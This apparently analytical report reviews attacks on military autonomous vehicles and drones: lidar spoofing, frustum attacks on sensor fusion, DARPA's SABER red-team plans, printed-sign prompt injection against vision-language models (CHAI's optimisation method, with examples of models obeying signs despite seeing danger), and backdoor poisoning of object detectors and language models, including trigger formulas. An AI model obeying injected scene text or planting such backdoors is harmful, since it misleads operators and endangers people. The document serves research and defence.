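A lidar can't easily distinguish its own reflected pulse from a similar pulse sent by someone else. If a false pulse arrives 20 nanoseconds before the real reflection, the object appears 3 metres closer. Injection attacks use such pulses to add points to the point cloud, and removal attacks use them to suppress real ones. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks could add a few hundred points, while the best can now falsify 99 percent of the points across 83 degrees of the sensor's view, or about 7,000 points.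 The best removal attack erases almost everything across 80 degrees, which is enough to cover the road ahead.

Aiming a laser at the lidar on a moving vehicle is much harder than aiming at a stationary one, and earlier demonstrations had used speeds of 5 kilometres an hour or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that finds the lidar on an approaching vehicle, tracks it and keeps the laser on it. They also designed a removal attack, which hides real objects from the lidar, for newer models that mark their pulses so that they can recognise them. They tested removal attacks on a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a private road at night. They limited these runs to 5 kilometres an hour to avoid damaging the site, so the tests with the driving software don't show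 what would happen at normal speed.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones in another study titled *SoK*. They still consider it difficult to place a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar, and they list other obstacles, including bad weather, limited angles, and sensors that check the timing of each pulse. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference instead of lasers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that this can alter the point cloud or switch the sensor off.

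An attacker can also target a vehicle's estimate of its own position. When satellite signals are jammed, as they often are in war, a vehicle can work out how far it has moved by comparing each lidar scan with earlier scans or a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot during a long journey.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes a stronger version of this attack. The older method injects a false curved wall that stays 50 metres from the lidar, while the new one varies the distance of the false points between 1 and 50 metres over five seconds. Against three positioning algorithms, the average success rate rose from 22.8 to 87.2 percent, probably because the algorithms treat most surroundings as stationary and so register the movement of the false points as movement of the vehicle. However, the researchers made this comparison by altering recorded point clouds.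 Of the two methods, only the older one had been shown to work with real equipment.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a 2025 paper on camera attacks, notes that lidar attacks usually need laser equipment or industrial 3D printers, while camera patches are cheap. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) studies attacks that use an object, rather than a laser, shaped to mislead the detector. The object needs no aiming once it is in place. The researchers found that attacks designed in simulation worked well enough in the real world for simulation to substitute for physical tests.

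### Making two sensors agree

Zhang, Luo and colleagues observe that a false reading gets through sensor fusion only if it dominates the combined result. An attacker can target the sensor that the software trusts most, or falsify something that the other sensor doesn't measure. A camera shows the direction of a car but not its distance, so false lidar points placed in front of or behind a real car, along the same line of sight, remain consistent with the image. Researchers call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that corresponds to a box in the image. The attack alters only the lidar data, but comparing the boxes from both sensors may not reveal it.

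Some printed patches work against both visible-light and thermal cameras, as described earlier, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) cites 3D-printed objects designed to fool a camera and a lidar together. The RAND team's 2022 statement that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor is therefore no longer a safe assumption.

Khan and Hasan proposed using two devices to create one false object. An infrared projector would put a pattern on the road for the camera, and a second device would inject matching points into the lidar. They simulated the attack without building either device, by pasting images of cars and pedestrians into 400 scenes from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and adding matching clusters of lidar points 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. An attack counted as a success if the system reported the right kind of object in the right place with a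 confidence above 0.5. This happened with 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5 percent overall.

That figure doesn't establish that fusion failed. Khan and Hasan describe their target as an early-fusion system, but it relies on PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar points alone. They also took their false objects from other KITTI scenes. A good detector should recognise a convincing copy of a pedestrian, so the result partly measures normal detection performance. The important comparison is with a test that uses the same lidar points but no camera image. If the success rate stayed near 85 percent, agreement between the sensors would have contributed little to the attack.

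In the successful attacks, the detector's median confidence in the fake pedestrians was only 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would have rejected at least half of them, though probably some real pedestrians too. Outside a simulation, the attacker would have to deliver both signals within the same processing cycle. The lidar that recorded the KITTI dataset takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, during which a vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres. The attacker would need to keep correcting for that movement and have a good estimate of how the two sensors are aligned.

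Only a few of the 48 studies that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed attacked sensor fusion, and the review lists a lack of real-world testing among the main gaps. It excluded drones and other robots because their sensors and software often differ from those of cars. Attack success rates from road scenes are therefore a poor guide to how an off-road military vehicle would perform.

### Fusion without an attacker

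The 2018 Uber crash shows that several sensors can fail without any interference. The RAND team noted that two of the car's three sensor systems did not correctly detect the pedestrian, and that the camera detected her only two seconds before impact. A majority vote would have overruled the one system that detected her correctly.

The crash is weaker evidence about well-designed fusion, because the team inferred from the investigators' timeline that the car was not really combining its sensors, but trusting whichever one reported a detection. The way the software handled its detections was at least as harmful. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, and it discarded the pedestrian's past positions every time her label changed, so it had an average of no more than 0.8 seconds of history at a time. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 1.1 metres in that time, but almost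 8 metres in the full 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the longer path is much easier to recognise as crossing a road.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that a fusion system keep a running record of the objects around it and match each new detection to that record regardless of its label. A truck that one sensor labels "truck" and another labels "unknown" would then remain one object with one path. This would also remove an easy way to attack software like Uber's. A patch could stop such software from predicting an object's movement by repeatedly changing its label, without hiding the object.

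### From a model to a whole vehicle

Most of the results above measure a detector's output. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that an attack that succeeds against one component doesn't necessarily harm the vehicle, because other software processes the error before the vehicle acts on it. That processing can weaken or strengthen the attack.

Movement usually weakens an attack that uses a printed patch, because the patch stays the same while the camera's distance and angle keep changing. Tracking can weaken or strengthen the attack. Suppose a tracker accepts an object once the detector has found it in three successive frames. A false object that appears in 20 percent of frames at random has a 0.8 percent chance of being accepted after its first three frames, while one that appears in 90 percent of frames has a 73 percent chance. After accepting the object, the tracker may keep it through frames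 in which the attack fails, so the planning software receives a steadier false object than the detector produced.

Prediction can also make up for an attack's limited range. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a false vehicle too far away to cause emergency braking by its position alone. If it appears to move, the software predicts a collision and brakes anyway. The attacker therefore doesn't have to create the false object at very close range, which current equipment does badly. *ATLAS* (2026) contains more than 460,000 altered lidar point clouds from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, so researchers can use it to test defences against attacks that build up over time. It covers false objects of 100 to 1,000 points and removal attacks whose strength depends on the width of the area to be erased.

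Human operators catch some errors but not others. In October 2026, DARPA tested four driverless vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that they moved and detected simulated enemies on their own, but a person had to approve any attack. According to OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, each detection reached the operator as a cropped image. An operator can use the image to reject a false target but, like the analysts in RAND's scenario, never sees a real target that the software missed. Requiring approval for attacks also doesn't help when a false obstacle makes the vehicle stop, because the vehicle controls its own movement.

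A system's response to uncertainty matters just as much. Stopping is often the safest response for a car on a public road, but it could be disastrous for a supply vehicle under fire. Developers add AI to many drones so that they can continue a mission when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. An enemy could therefore jam the link first, forcing the drone to rely on its AI, and then mislead the AI through the drone's cameras. Testing the camera model alone would miss this combination.

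### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to test such combinations of sensors. Its earlier GARD programme produced tools for testing models, whereas SABER attacks complete vehicles. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, the programme is needed because the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers usually have far more control in laboratory attacks than an enemy would have, and DARPA considers such attacks undemonstrated in operational settings. The risk could therefore be high or low, and neither RAND's scepticism nor the more alarming results have been tested in the field.

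SABER is to build an AI red team, a group authorised to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its programme manager, Bastian, set out the design in a briefing, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The team can combine physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. For instance, it might break into a system to corrupt the camera feed, or place a patch along the route. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model", including the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

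The plan covers 24 months in four stages:

| Stage | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 4 months | Plan the exercises |
| First exercise series | 9 months | Attack a ground vehicle |
| Second exercise series | 9 months | Attack a rotary-wing drone |
| Wrap-up | 2 months | Record methods and estimate risks |

Each series has four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) specifies events of at least seven days. One of the questions in the FAQ identifies the ground vehicle as one from RACER, the programme behind the Fort Knox test. It lists colour cameras and lidar for the vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras for the drone. Bastian's briefing also lists GPS, radar and a thermal camera for the ground vehicle. According to Daigle's *Autonomous "Grand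 Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (2026), RACER's software drives off-road without GPS or stored routes, so the vehicle depends heavily on its own sensors.

DARPA told applicants that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors at once. It also plans to vary how much the team knows about its target, from full access to almost none, which would address a major weakness of the published studies. The programme excludes large language models and other foundation models, so it does not cover written signs that mislead a drone's vision-language model.

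### What the exercises would measure

For the ground vehicle, the main measure is average speed. For the drone, it is how often the mission succeeds or fails. Both are more useful to a commander than a detector's mAP, because they include the effects of tracking, planning and fallback behaviour. SABER then combines the damage with the effort behind it in a score for the red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

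P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. The first experiment in each series sets a baseline for R, and the targets for the later ones are increases of 10, 20 and 40 percent.

Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and the attack slows it to 10, so P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, R is 2.5. If the red team then halves its time and cost, R rises to about 3.5, which meets the 40 percent target even though the vehicle is no slower than before. A higher score can therefore mean that attacks have become faster and less expensive, more damaging, or both, and readers would need the separate values of P, T and C to tell which.

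The briefing is also inconsistent about the drone. It lists the mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack, but then a more damaging attack would increase P and lower the red team's score. The formula works if P uses the success rate under attack instead. Bastian also calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, although 1/R falls as attacks become more effective.

No results from the exercises appear to be public, but we can infer little from their absence, since SABER is classified at the Secret level and DARPA must approve any publication. The work may also be running late. DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, so the ground exercises would have run between about March and November 2026. But Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract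 only in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Kitware is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

DARPA told applicants that SABER is meant to find vulnerabilities, not to develop defences, although Kitware's announcement mentions techniques to protect against attacks. The red team will, however, share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. SABER also excludes conventional cyber and electronic attacks that do not work through the AI, so even full results won't directly test RAND's claim that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to achieve the same result.

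## Written signs that redirect a drone's vision-language model

DARPA's SABER exercises leave out vision-language models, which, unlike the detectors described so far, can read text. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and replies in words. An operator can ask a drone in ordinary language to find a particular car or choose a safe roof, and the model may handle scenes that nobody anticipated in training. But it may also treat writing in the scene as part of its instructions.

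Signs can redirect the model because its design doesn't reliably separate the operator's instructions from text in the camera image, and because developers train language models to follow instructions. Software turns the operator's request into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or part of a word. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors of the same kind, and a language model processes them all together. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for outside text that changes what a model does. UC Santa Cruz (2026) said the problem had been purely digital until its own researchers put the text on signs. But *Devil in the Lens* (2026) points out that an earlier method, SceneTAP, had already produced misleading text that still worked after being printed and rephotographed.

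Unlike an adversarial patch, which looks like meaningless colours to a person, a written sign means much the same to a person and to the model. An attacker can therefore design one without computing gradients, but anybody who sees the sign can read it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tried both methods on a drone choosing between two roofs. A patch that covered 5.5 percent of the image, designed with full access to the model, succeeded 10 percent of the time, and one that covered 64 percent succeeded 40 percent of the time. Their written signs did better, but they were tested against different models, so the comparison is rough.

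### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") is a black-box attack, but the attacker can send the model test images and read its answers. The attacker also has the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the drone's developers give the model.

Like a printed patch, the sign has to work on many images of the scene. CHAI looks for the design π that makes this sum as large as possible:

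Σ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

Here g(Iᵢ, π) is image i with the sign added, p is the prompt, f is the model, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The term in brackets is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum is the number of images on which the sign works.

The search has two stages. In the wording stage, another language model generates short phrases. The software tests each phrase on the target in plain, contrasting colours and feeds the result back to that model to improve later phrases. In the appearance stage, an optimiser tries random combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It keeps the most successful ones and makes similar combinations more likely in the next round. To keep the search manageable, the team used at most ten phrases.

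The choice of phrase and the optimisation of its colours both mattered on the landing task. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6 percent of the time, a good phrase in plain colours 26 percent, and a good phrase in optimised colours 73 percent. On a vehicle-tracking task, the same three figures were 0, 87 and 92 percent, so nearly all of the effect came from the wording.

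### What the tests measured

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model with public weights. In the landing task, the drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign directed it to the crowded one. The driving task used DriveLM, which prompts the model with a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. The tracking task used CloudTrack, in which a detector finds candidate vehicles and the model checks which one matches a description. For this task, the attacker put police lettering on an ordinary car.

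| Task | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6% | 73% |
| Landing | InternVL | 16% | 27% | 66% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6% | 56% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77% | 92% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15% | 43% | 93% |
| Robot car, sign on obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | not tested | 88% |
| Robot car, sign on obstacle | InternVL | 17% | not tested | 54% |

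CHAI's success rates against GPT-4o were 72.75 percent on landing and 81.78 percent on driving. An earlier version of Burbano and colleagues' paper gave 68.1 percent for landing, and press accounts such as The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* repeat that figure. The revision also lowered the reported success rate of SceneTAP, a baseline, against InternVL on the tracking task from 82.5 to 42.5 percent, which makes CHAI's advantage look much larger.

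The column without a sign shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway. InternVL did so in 29 percent of the driving tests, so the sign raised that rate by only about 25 percentage points. The team collected more than a hundred images in total but didn't report the number for each task.

The landing, driving and tracking results come from digital attacks. The driving images were real street photographs, and the others came from a simulator. The signs also worked on images the optimiser hadn't used, and GPT-4o's rates were almost unchanged at 71, 82 and 91 percent. A sign designed for a single view of a roof did better on that view (84 percent) but succeeded only 48 percent of the time on new images.

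The often-quoted figure of 92 percent for landing comes from a separate closed-loop simulation, in which the model's answers steered a simulated drone and so determined which images the model received next. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, it chose that roof in 92 percent of runs. Burbano and colleagues don't name the model or give the number of runs. They also replayed the same flight path over the same two roofs, so the result is weak evidence about other sites. The 92 percent figure isn't comparable with the 73 percent figure, because the scene and the hazard were different.

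Only the last test used real vehicles, which were small robot cars, not drones. One car stood in the path of another, whose model should have ordered a stop. The team printed the signs and put them either on the obstacle or beside it. A sign designed for GPT-4o succeeded 92.5 percent of the time when placed beside the obstacle, slightly more often than when placed on it. The rates appear to count the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The Decoder wrote that CHAI works "in actual field conditions", which overstates a test of small cars in a hallway.

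### Seeing the danger and following the sign

In one robot-car example, GPT-4o described the obstacle and warned that driving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to drive forward because the sign suggested this was safe. In a driving example, the model braked when there was no sign. When a sign was added, it chose to turn while pedestrians were crossing and explained that the turn complied with the traffic signal.

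Unlike a patch that hides an object, a sign leaves the person or obstacle in the model's description of the scene. The model errs when it weighs that description against the sign. It is partly right to give signs weight, because cars have to obey real ones, but it lacks a good test of whether a sign has any authority or whether obeying it would be dangerous.

The tracking attack is closer to a traditional disguise than to a hijacked command, because police lettering on a civilian car could also fool a person, at least from a distance.

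*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) looked at many more explanations. The team put notes in a workspace where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables, and sent photographs of it to three models. The models mentioned the note in 99.9 percent of the 1,105 successful attacks, and the team concluded that compliance is nearly always "conscious". That conclusion goes too far, because the required answer format put the choice of object and basket before the reasoning, so the explanation may only be a justification produced afterwards. The mentions do show that the models had read the note.

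### Later attacks and newer models

Samarakoon and colleagues ran 5,670 trials without moving the robot. The notes succeeded in 27.0 percent of attacks on GPT-4o, 29.4 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the outcome, so the attacks depended on what the notes said. Ordinary-looking labels never worked, while notes that claimed official authority succeeded 57 to 80 percent of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini. The team repeated each combination of image, command and model ten times, so the trials are not fully independent.

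More detailed orders did not protect the models. When the operator stated the whole sorting rule, the attack's success rate against Gemini rose from 21 percent with a simple command to 41 percent. The researchers suggest that a stated rule gives the attacker something to rewrite.

Qwen rejected most of the notes it mentioned. It explicitly rejected the note in 20.2 percent of about 1,710 failed attacks, or roughly 345 times, and followed it only 90 times. These figures contradict the paper's claim that Qwen resisted through inattention and complied whenever it mentioned the note.

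The attack in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works without one of CHAI's advantages. The attacker doesn't know the user's request and can't query the deployed system, but does know the system's name. Models were more likely to follow a sign that matched the name they had been given. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the attack succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time against six models. This measure is lenient because it counts any reply containing the attacker's chosen word as a success, even if the reply rejects the instruction.

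The attack's success rate fell from between 81 and 99 percent when the sign was 1 metre away to between 5 and 36 percent at 5 metres. At a viewing angle of 60 degrees it fell to between 3 and 31 percent, although Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewpoint. In their outdoor simulation, the object carrying the text had to fill a large part of the picture for the attack to work reliably. When it filled 5 percent, only two of the six models still followed the text more than a quarter of the time.

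A drone's camera with a 70-degree horizontal view, pointing straight down from 50 metres, covers about 70 by 53 metres of ground. Five percent of the picture is then a square with sides of nearly 14 metres. At 10 metres, the sides shrink to less than 3 metres, so a drone that is about to land is much easier to mislead than one passing overhead. Software that zooms in on each object before passing the image to the model would also make smaller writing legible.

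These studies support CHAI's general finding without repeating its tests, and none covers the leading models of late 2026. Results also differ too much between models to predict how newer ones would behave. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports that attack text was about five times as effective against GPT-4o when typed as when shown in an image, but about equally effective either way against Qwen3-VL. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites an average accuracy loss of 26 percentage points across 99 models when images contained misleading text. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text meant to delay a robot by making its model reason for too long, which could matter to a drone in flight even if the model's final answer is correct.

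### Defences

Burbano and colleagues proposed filters, further training and methods with mathematical guarantees, but tested none of them. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against their notes:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the model again whether its plan fits the order | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
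| Find and cover all text before the model sees it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack, but the attackers did not try to evade the text finder, for instance with unusual lettering. Covering text also prevents the model from reading anything useful. Ling and colleagues found the same trade-off. Strict masking protected their models best, but masking only certain keywords kept more information.

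*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes a defense meant to keep more of the image intact. The software finds text that seems likely to affect the model's answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant phrases, and checks whether the resulting answers agree. Lu, Yin and Huang report a recovery rate of 67.9 to 75.0 percent and a harm rate of 0.5 to 1.1 percent, on image benchmarks rather than moving robots. At that recovery rate, a quarter or more of the attacks would still succeed, which is a lot for a drone choosing where to land.

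In CHAI's examples, the model often reports the danger correctly, so another safeguard could be separate software that vetoes any landing on a roof where a detector finds people, whatever the model recommends. Burbano and colleagues similarly argue that a robot must judge whether an instruction suits the robot's surroundings and mission. None of these studies tests such a veto.

### What this means for military systems

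Burbano and colleagues acknowledge funding from the US Air Force's research office. The funding shows official interest in the problem, but not that the Air Force uses vision-language models. Neither their paper nor the later studies identify a military drone or image-analysis tool built on one, so they can't establish that any fielded system has this weakness.

If an armed force used a vision-language model on a drone, the basic mechanism of the attack would probably still work, because it depends on how these models combine text and images, not on the civilian task. CHAI's success rates would not carry over, because its attacker had the system prompt, which an army would keep secret, and could test signs on the target model. Secrecy would help less if the army used a commercial or public model, because an enemy could test signs on its own copy. But the enemy would still have to guess the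 prompt, the camera's height and what other software checks the model's answer.

Military drones may also be easier to defend than cars. One possible defense is authentication, which means accepting instructions only from approved sources. Burbano and colleagues reject it as a general solution because a car on a public street has to respond to strangers such as road workers. A military drone rarely needs to take orders from a sign, so its developers could reasonably make it ignore all such orders. Image-analysis tools are harder to protect in this way because an analyst may want the model to read text the enemy has painted, such as a ship's hull number or the markings on a truck.

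## Poisoned training data in military object detectors

Keeping a drone's instructions secret and making it ignore signs won't protect it if somebody altered its model's training data. Researchers have planted backdoors in civilian object detectors by poisoning 10 to 30 percent of the training images. In the main public test on pictures of military vehicles, poisoning 20 percent had little effect. Poisoning 30 or 40 percent caused many errors, but most of them probably came from the wrong labels rather than the backdoor's trigger.

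### Where outsiders can alter the data

Developers seldom train military detectors on military images alone. They usually take a model pretrained on a large public dataset, such as COCO's 328,000 photographs of everyday objects, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. According to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, this civilian practice is spreading to military projects because building a detector without it is very slow and sometimes impossible.

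An attacker's first opportunity to poison training data comes when developers collect it. Some public datasets are spread across many websites, and developers download the pieces when they need them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could buy an expired web domain that still hosts part of a dataset and replace the files. If the labels are stored in a separate list, the attacker can replace a picture of a car with one of a tank while the label remains "car".

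Next, people draw a box around each object and name it. A dishonest contractor or employee can change these labels without breaking into any system. An armed force that buys a finished model also inherits any poison in the supplier's data. Attackers can upload a tampered model under a name that resembles a trusted one, or break into the platform that stores the real one. Reese and colleagues cite security researchers who gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. An attacker with permission to change files there could edit a model's weights without changing its training data.

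Retraining brings in new images, and the enemy controls some of what they show. Engineers who retrain a detector against a newly discovered patch use pictures of scenes that the enemy arranged. The enemy doesn't choose the labels, and analysts would still label a marked tank "tank". But even with correct labels, an enemy could paint the same marking on every tank for a year so that the model comes to rely on it, and then remove it. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov cites a similar scenario from West Point's Modern War Institute, in which an enemy manipulates how its vehicles look in training images.

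### How a backdoor forms

Suppose an attacker wants a detector to report tanks as cars whenever they carry a small checkerboard. The attacker adds the checkerboard to some of the training pictures of tanks by blending it into the pixels:

x_poisoned = α · trigger + (1 − α) · x

Here x is the part of the image under the checkerboard, and α sets how opaque the checkerboard is. The attacker then changes the label on those tanks to "car".

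A toy detector shows what training does with these pictures. It computes the score

s = w₁a + w₂b

where a is 1 if the object has the shape of a tank, b is 1 if a checkerboard is present, and both are otherwise 0. A positive score means "tank" and a negative one means "car". Early in training, w₁ is 4 and w₂ is 0, so a marked tank scores 4. Its label says "car", so the loss is high, and the training algorithm lowers both weights. Unmarked tanks then push w₁ back up, but they have no effect on w₂, because b is 0 for them. After many rounds, w₁ is 4 again and w₂ has dropped to −7. An unmarked tank still scores 4, while a marked one scores −3 and becomes a car.

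Testing this detector on clean images can't reveal the backdoor, however many are used, because every clean tank scores 4 whatever the value of w₂. Further training on clean images wouldn't change w₂ either. In real networks, however, the same weights serve many features, so clean training can weaken a backdoor by accident.

The attack can also fail in a way that shows up in clean tests. If the network never learns to detect the checkerboard, it is effectively training on similar tanks with conflicting labels. If 40 percent of them are labeled "car", its predictions become uncertain for every tank, marked or not.

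### BadDet and its successors

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) extended backdoors from classifiers to object detectors. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on public photographs they had poisoned, with "person" as the target class. The attacker could change images and labels but could not control the training. The last column of the table gives the attack's success rate after the team fine-tuned the poisoned models on a different, clean dataset.

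| Aim | Change to the labels | Images poisoned | Success | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a person | Add a box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| Mislabel marked objects | Rename each one "person" | 30% | 59–88% | 18% |
| Mislabel every object in view | Rename them all "person" | 30% | 47–76% | 14–15% |
| Hide a person | Delete the person's box | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

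Making the detector report a person who wasn't there was easiest because it only had to recognise the trigger. To hide a person, the trigger had to override the evidence that somebody was there. The team checked whether the trigger was simply covering people up, but it hid fewer than 5 percent of them from an unpoisoned detector.

Chan and colleagues attribute the low rates for mislabelling after fine-tuning partly to differences in how the two datasets define some classes. For instance, a "TV" can be a computer monitor in one dataset, while the other includes only televisions. An army that fine-tunes on data with the same definitions might therefore remove less of the backdoor.

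A detector can draw two boxes around one object, and *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) found that *BadDet* had counted a mislabelling as a success even if the correct label was still there. On COCO, the poisoned detectors still reported the correct class for 45 to 76 percent of the marked objects. An analyst who sees both "tank" and "car" on the same vehicle has good reason to look more closely.

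Their own attack removes most of these duplicates by adding a penalty to the training loss:

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

Here z is the detector's score for the correct class of a marked object, τ is a threshold, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty rises steeply once z passes τ, so the detector learns to give marked objects a low score for their true class. With half of the images poisoned, this reduced the share of objects that kept their correct label to about 3 percent or less. But the attacker needs control of the training program as well as the data, which is realistic for a dishonest supplier but not for somebody who posts pictures online.

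Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. In their tests, the attack's success depended heavily on the model. On traffic signs, deleting the bounding boxes of marked objects from the training data hid 94 percent of such objects from the DINO detector but only 4 percent from Faster R-CNN. DINO's mAP on clean images fell by just three points, so the attack could well have gone unnoticed. An attacker who doesn't know which design the victim will train can't count on the DINO result.

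The same team tested triggers on photographs of real signs. *BadDet+* hid 60 to 85 percent of the signs, compared with 93 to 98 percent when the team added the trigger digitally. The trigger was a plain blue square. Backdoor attackers can choose a large, simple pattern that a distant camera can still resolve, because they train the model to respond to it. The designer of an evasion patch must instead find a pattern that causes errors in an existing model. Backdoor triggers could therefore work from greater heights than the patches in RAND's Jeep trial, although photographs of road signs can't establish that.

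Newer attacks mostly combine the same effects. *ODPure* (2026) still groups attacks by whether they make the detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that aren't there. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an earlier method, AnywhereDoor, in which one trigger placed anywhere in the image can cause different errors.

### A test on military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues had no large public set of military images, so they built MilCivVeh from 1,456 pictures on public websites, with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They used the *BadDet* attack that mislabels every object in view, with "military truck" as the target label. They added a colourful patch to a share of the training images, changed all the labels in those images to "truck", and fine-tuned two pretrained detectors. The ranges below cover nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide.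 F1 combines a detector's precision and recall into one score, where 100 percent is best.

| Detector | Images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 95% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

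The detectors often mistook objects in clean images for trucks at least as frequently as objects in marked ones, so these were not really backdoors. Larger patches didn't work consistently better than small ones. The poisoned detectors had apparently learned that tanks and cars are sometimes trucks, as the toy detector would if it failed to detect the checkerboard. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong labels seem to matter more than the patch, but still conclude that military detectors are "indeed vulnerable" to *BadDet*. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that mislabelling a third of a small dataset makes the detector worse, which any test on correctly labelled images would reveal.

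Poisoning this much data would also be hard. At a 30 percent poisoning rate, the attacker would have to alter up to 437 of the 1,456 images. An outsider could hardly do this to a military dataset on a secure network, though a contractor who labels a large share of the images could. In a public dataset of 118,000 training images, the size of a common version of COCO, 30 percent is about 35,000 images. Liezenga and colleagues add that an attacker would need a lot of trial and error to find a good patch size and poisoning rate, and probably couldn't do this unnoticed.

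They expect more danger from clean-label attacks, which alter images but leave the labels correct, if someone adapts them from classifiers to detectors. At least one such method already existed. Dunnett and colleagues tested Align, a 2023 attack that puts triggers in the background of training images so that the detector associates them with empty space. Checking labels would not catch it. The attack hid 32 to 38 percent of marked objects in COCO, and 55 to 80 percent when the team varied the trigger's size during training.

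The test has other limits. Most of the pictures show vehicles from the ground, while a drone would photograph them from above. The team also added every patch digitally. With only three classes and so few images, the dataset can't show what would happen to a detector trained on a large military archive.

### Why 250 documents does not mean 250 images

Discussions of military data poisoning often cite a much smaller number, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). In that paper, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included poisoned documents. Each of these contained some ordinary text and a trigger phrase, followed by several hundred random words or parts of words. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared in their input, then produced gibberish.

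The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 for every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data.

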